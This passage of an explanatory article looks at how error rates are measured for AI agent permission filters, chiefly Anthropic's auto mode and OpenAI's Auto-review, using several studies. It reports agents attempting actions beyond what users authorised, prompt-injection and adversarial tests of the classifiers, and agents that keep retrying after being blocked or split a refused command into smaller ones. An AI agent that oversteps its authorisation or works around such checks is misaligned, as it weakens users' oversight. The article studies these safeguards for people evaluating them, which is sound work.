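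Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is hard to interpret because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto mode sessions, and each group contained 100 harmful sessions, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. People also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

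The company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which text that the agent read contained malicious instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is weak evidence that the filter works.

### Why the independent test found more errors

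Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its exact scope was not. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" when the system held several similar jobs, some belonging to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected at least one thing the user had not authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them. It also refused 22 of the 111 legitimate actions.

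They warn against comparing their 81.0% directly with Anthropic's 17%, and there are at least three reasons for the gap.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which permitted and forbidden targets were close together, so 56% of the agent's actions went beyond what was permitted. Ordinary sessions contain far fewer such cases.

Ji and colleagues also used a different standard from Anthropic's to label actions. They listed in advance the items each request covered, and counted an action as dangerous if it touched anything else. A Claude model applied this rule to each action. A person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would change the false negative rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The rule counts an overstep as dangerous even if no user would have minded it, whereas in Anthropic's sample of 52, an action counted only if somebody had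 objected to it.

The classifier was never given 93 of the 253 actions, because they were of a kind that auto mode approves automatically. The 51 dangerous ones among them count as misses. Leaving out all 93 gives a false negative rate of 64 / 91, or 70.3%. It also raises the false positive rate from 22 / 111, or 19.8%, to 22 / 69, or 31.9%, because the same 22 mistaken refusals are divided by fewer safe actions. Someone deciding whether to use auto mode needs the rates for all 253 actions, while an engineer trying to improve the classifier needs the rates for the 160 it judged.

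Both false negative rates can be right for their own cases. The independent result does show that the 17% doesn't carry over to vague instructions, and even a modest share of such instructions would make a difference. If one dangerous action in ten came from requests like these, and the other nine resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall false negative rate would be

0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81% = 23%

Anthropic has strengthened auto mode's classifier since April, after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks. The share of those attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a new false positive rate with that result, so readers can't tell whether the stronger classifier also refuses more harmless actions.

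### Most refusals can be mistaken

If dangerous actions are rare, most refusals can be mistaken even with a false positive rate of 0.4%. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The filter catches 83 of the dangerous actions and refuses about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about four in five of its 483 refusals are mistaken.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused | False discovery rate |
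|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 98% |

The uncertainty about the 17% false negative rate hardly matters here. If the true rate were 9% or 30%, the middle row would show 81% or 85%. The share of dangerous actions matters far more, but Anthropic's tests do not measure it, so the one in 1,000 figure is an assumption.

The independent test shows the same effect in reverse. The false positive rate in that test was about 50 times Anthropic's, but only 22 of the 49 refusals (45%) were mistaken, because more than half of the proposed actions were dangerous.

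A false discovery rate of 83% may be acceptable here because each mistake does little harm, though it would be intolerable for loans. Anthropic describes a typical false positive as a single retry in which the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way. Mistakes are more harmful when the agent runs without a user present, because three mistaken refusals in a row would end the job.

For the same reason, the number of refusals is poor evidence that a filter is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would also have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto could check whether false positives explain its refusals by re-judging a random sample of them.

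### Identical commands with different effects

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured false positives without asking anyone to label real actions. They built 102 dangerous tasks in which the agent runs a program that also destroys a file it should have left alone. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless program, so refusing the command in a safe twin is always a false positive.

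In this test, auto mode refused the command in four of the 102 safe twins (3.9%). With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any filter. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product people use.

A filter that sees only the request and the command can't tell a dangerous task from its safe twin, so it tends to refuse both or neither. Wu and colleagues' system instead runs each command on a copy of the workspace with no network connection, records what changes, and then decides whether to keep the result. It refused the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe twins. When the same AI model judged without the record of changes, it refused 61.8% of the safe twins.

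If the log records only the text of a refused command, a reviewer can't work out later whether the refusal was right, because the answer depends on files that may since have changed. The log also needs a copy of those files or a record of what the command would have done. A trial run on a copy of the files can produce that record, but it can't safely show effects outside the copy, such as a message to another company's server, and the program may behave differently the next time it runs.

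### Small errors across many rules

Some filters check each action against a list of separate rules. Even if each rule has a low false positive rate, the false positives can add up to constant interruptions. Beno (2026) measured this in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, using 2,643 invented agent actions. One AI model wrote and labelled the actions, and a second labelled them again without seeing the first model's labels. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of filter.

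With one-sentence definitions of the rules, one of the models he tested as a filter had an average false positive rate of 2.5% per rule. It checked 23 rules that could stop an action, and at least one of them fired on 77 of 252 harmless actions, or 30.6%. If the rules had made their mistakes independently, the expected figure would have been about 44%:

1 − (1 − 0.025)²³ = 44%

The actual figure was probably lower because several rules often misfired on the same action.

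Beno then added examples of what each rule did and did not cover. Interruptions of harmless actions fell to 4.8%, and recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. On scenarios written later, interruptions fell from 15 to four out of 60. Clearer rules reduced both kinds of error, whereas changing a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. Error rates can therefore change severalfold without any change to the model, which is another reason to log the version of the rules.

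### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI has a similar filter for its coding agent, Codex. The agent can act freely inside a restricted environment called a sandbox, and a second AI system reviews any request to do something outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

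The refusal rate is therefore 1% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions. The first figure is higher than Anthropic's 0.4% and the second is lower, but neither is directly comparable because Anthropic's figure is a false positive rate.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on actions that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This test treats a user's approval as proof that the action was safe. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the actions that users had approved. For example, if one in every 1,000 approved actions was dangerous and the reviewer refused it, one of its nine refusals per 1,000 was correct.

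The reviewer had a recall of 90.3% on artificial cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and Anthropic's classifier had a recall of 83% on real cases. Because the two companies used different cases, these figures don't show which filter is better.

OpenAI keeps transcripts of these reviews on the user's computer by default, and suggests analysing them before changing any permissions. Users can therefore judge for themselves whether each refusal was right, although the company's software writes the record.

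### Retries in agent logs

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts can inflate a count of refusals. They ran their 12 agents under a strict security policy that limited the websites the agents could reach, the files they could change and their administrative powers. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records, 675 included at least one blocked action.

| What the policy blocked | Runs affected | Average blocks per affected run | Approximate total |
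|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | 500 | 10.5 | 5,250 |
| Administrative powers | 283 | 1.4 | 400 |
| Changes to protected files | 158 | about 1 | 150 |

Network access accounts for about nine in ten blocked actions. Blocks on network access produced 13 times as many log entries as blocks on administrative powers, but affected less than twice as many runs. The researchers attribute most of the difference to agents that kept retrying after being blocked.

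The false discovery rate is also distorted when agents retry some refused requests more often than others. If a filter wrongly refused network access in ten sessions and rightly refused administrative powers in another ten, and agents retried as often as these did, the log would contain 105 mistaken refusals and 14 correct ones. The false discovery rate would be 88% if each log entry were counted, but 50% if each session were counted once.

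Retries also affect sampling. Five of the 88 tasks with usable records produced half of all the blocked actions. A reviewer who drew 100 blocked actions from the log at random would expect about 50 to come from those five tasks, and many would be near copies. Drawing sessions first and then one refusal from each would give a more varied sample, but the reviewer would need to weight the results by the number of separate refusals in each session.

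Counts from different systems may not be comparable even after this correction. In Davidovich and colleagues' study, the agents did not know a policy was in force and saw only ordinary error messages, which may have encouraged them to try again. Auto mode gives the agent a reason for each refusal and stops after three in a row, so the same agent would probably produce fewer log entries there.

The independent test of auto mode has this problem on a smaller scale. When auto mode refused a command to restart several services at once, the agent often tried again with one service at a time, and each further refusal counted as a new false positive. Auto mode refused 13 of the 40 legitimate restarts, but some of those 13 refusals were repeats of the same mistake.
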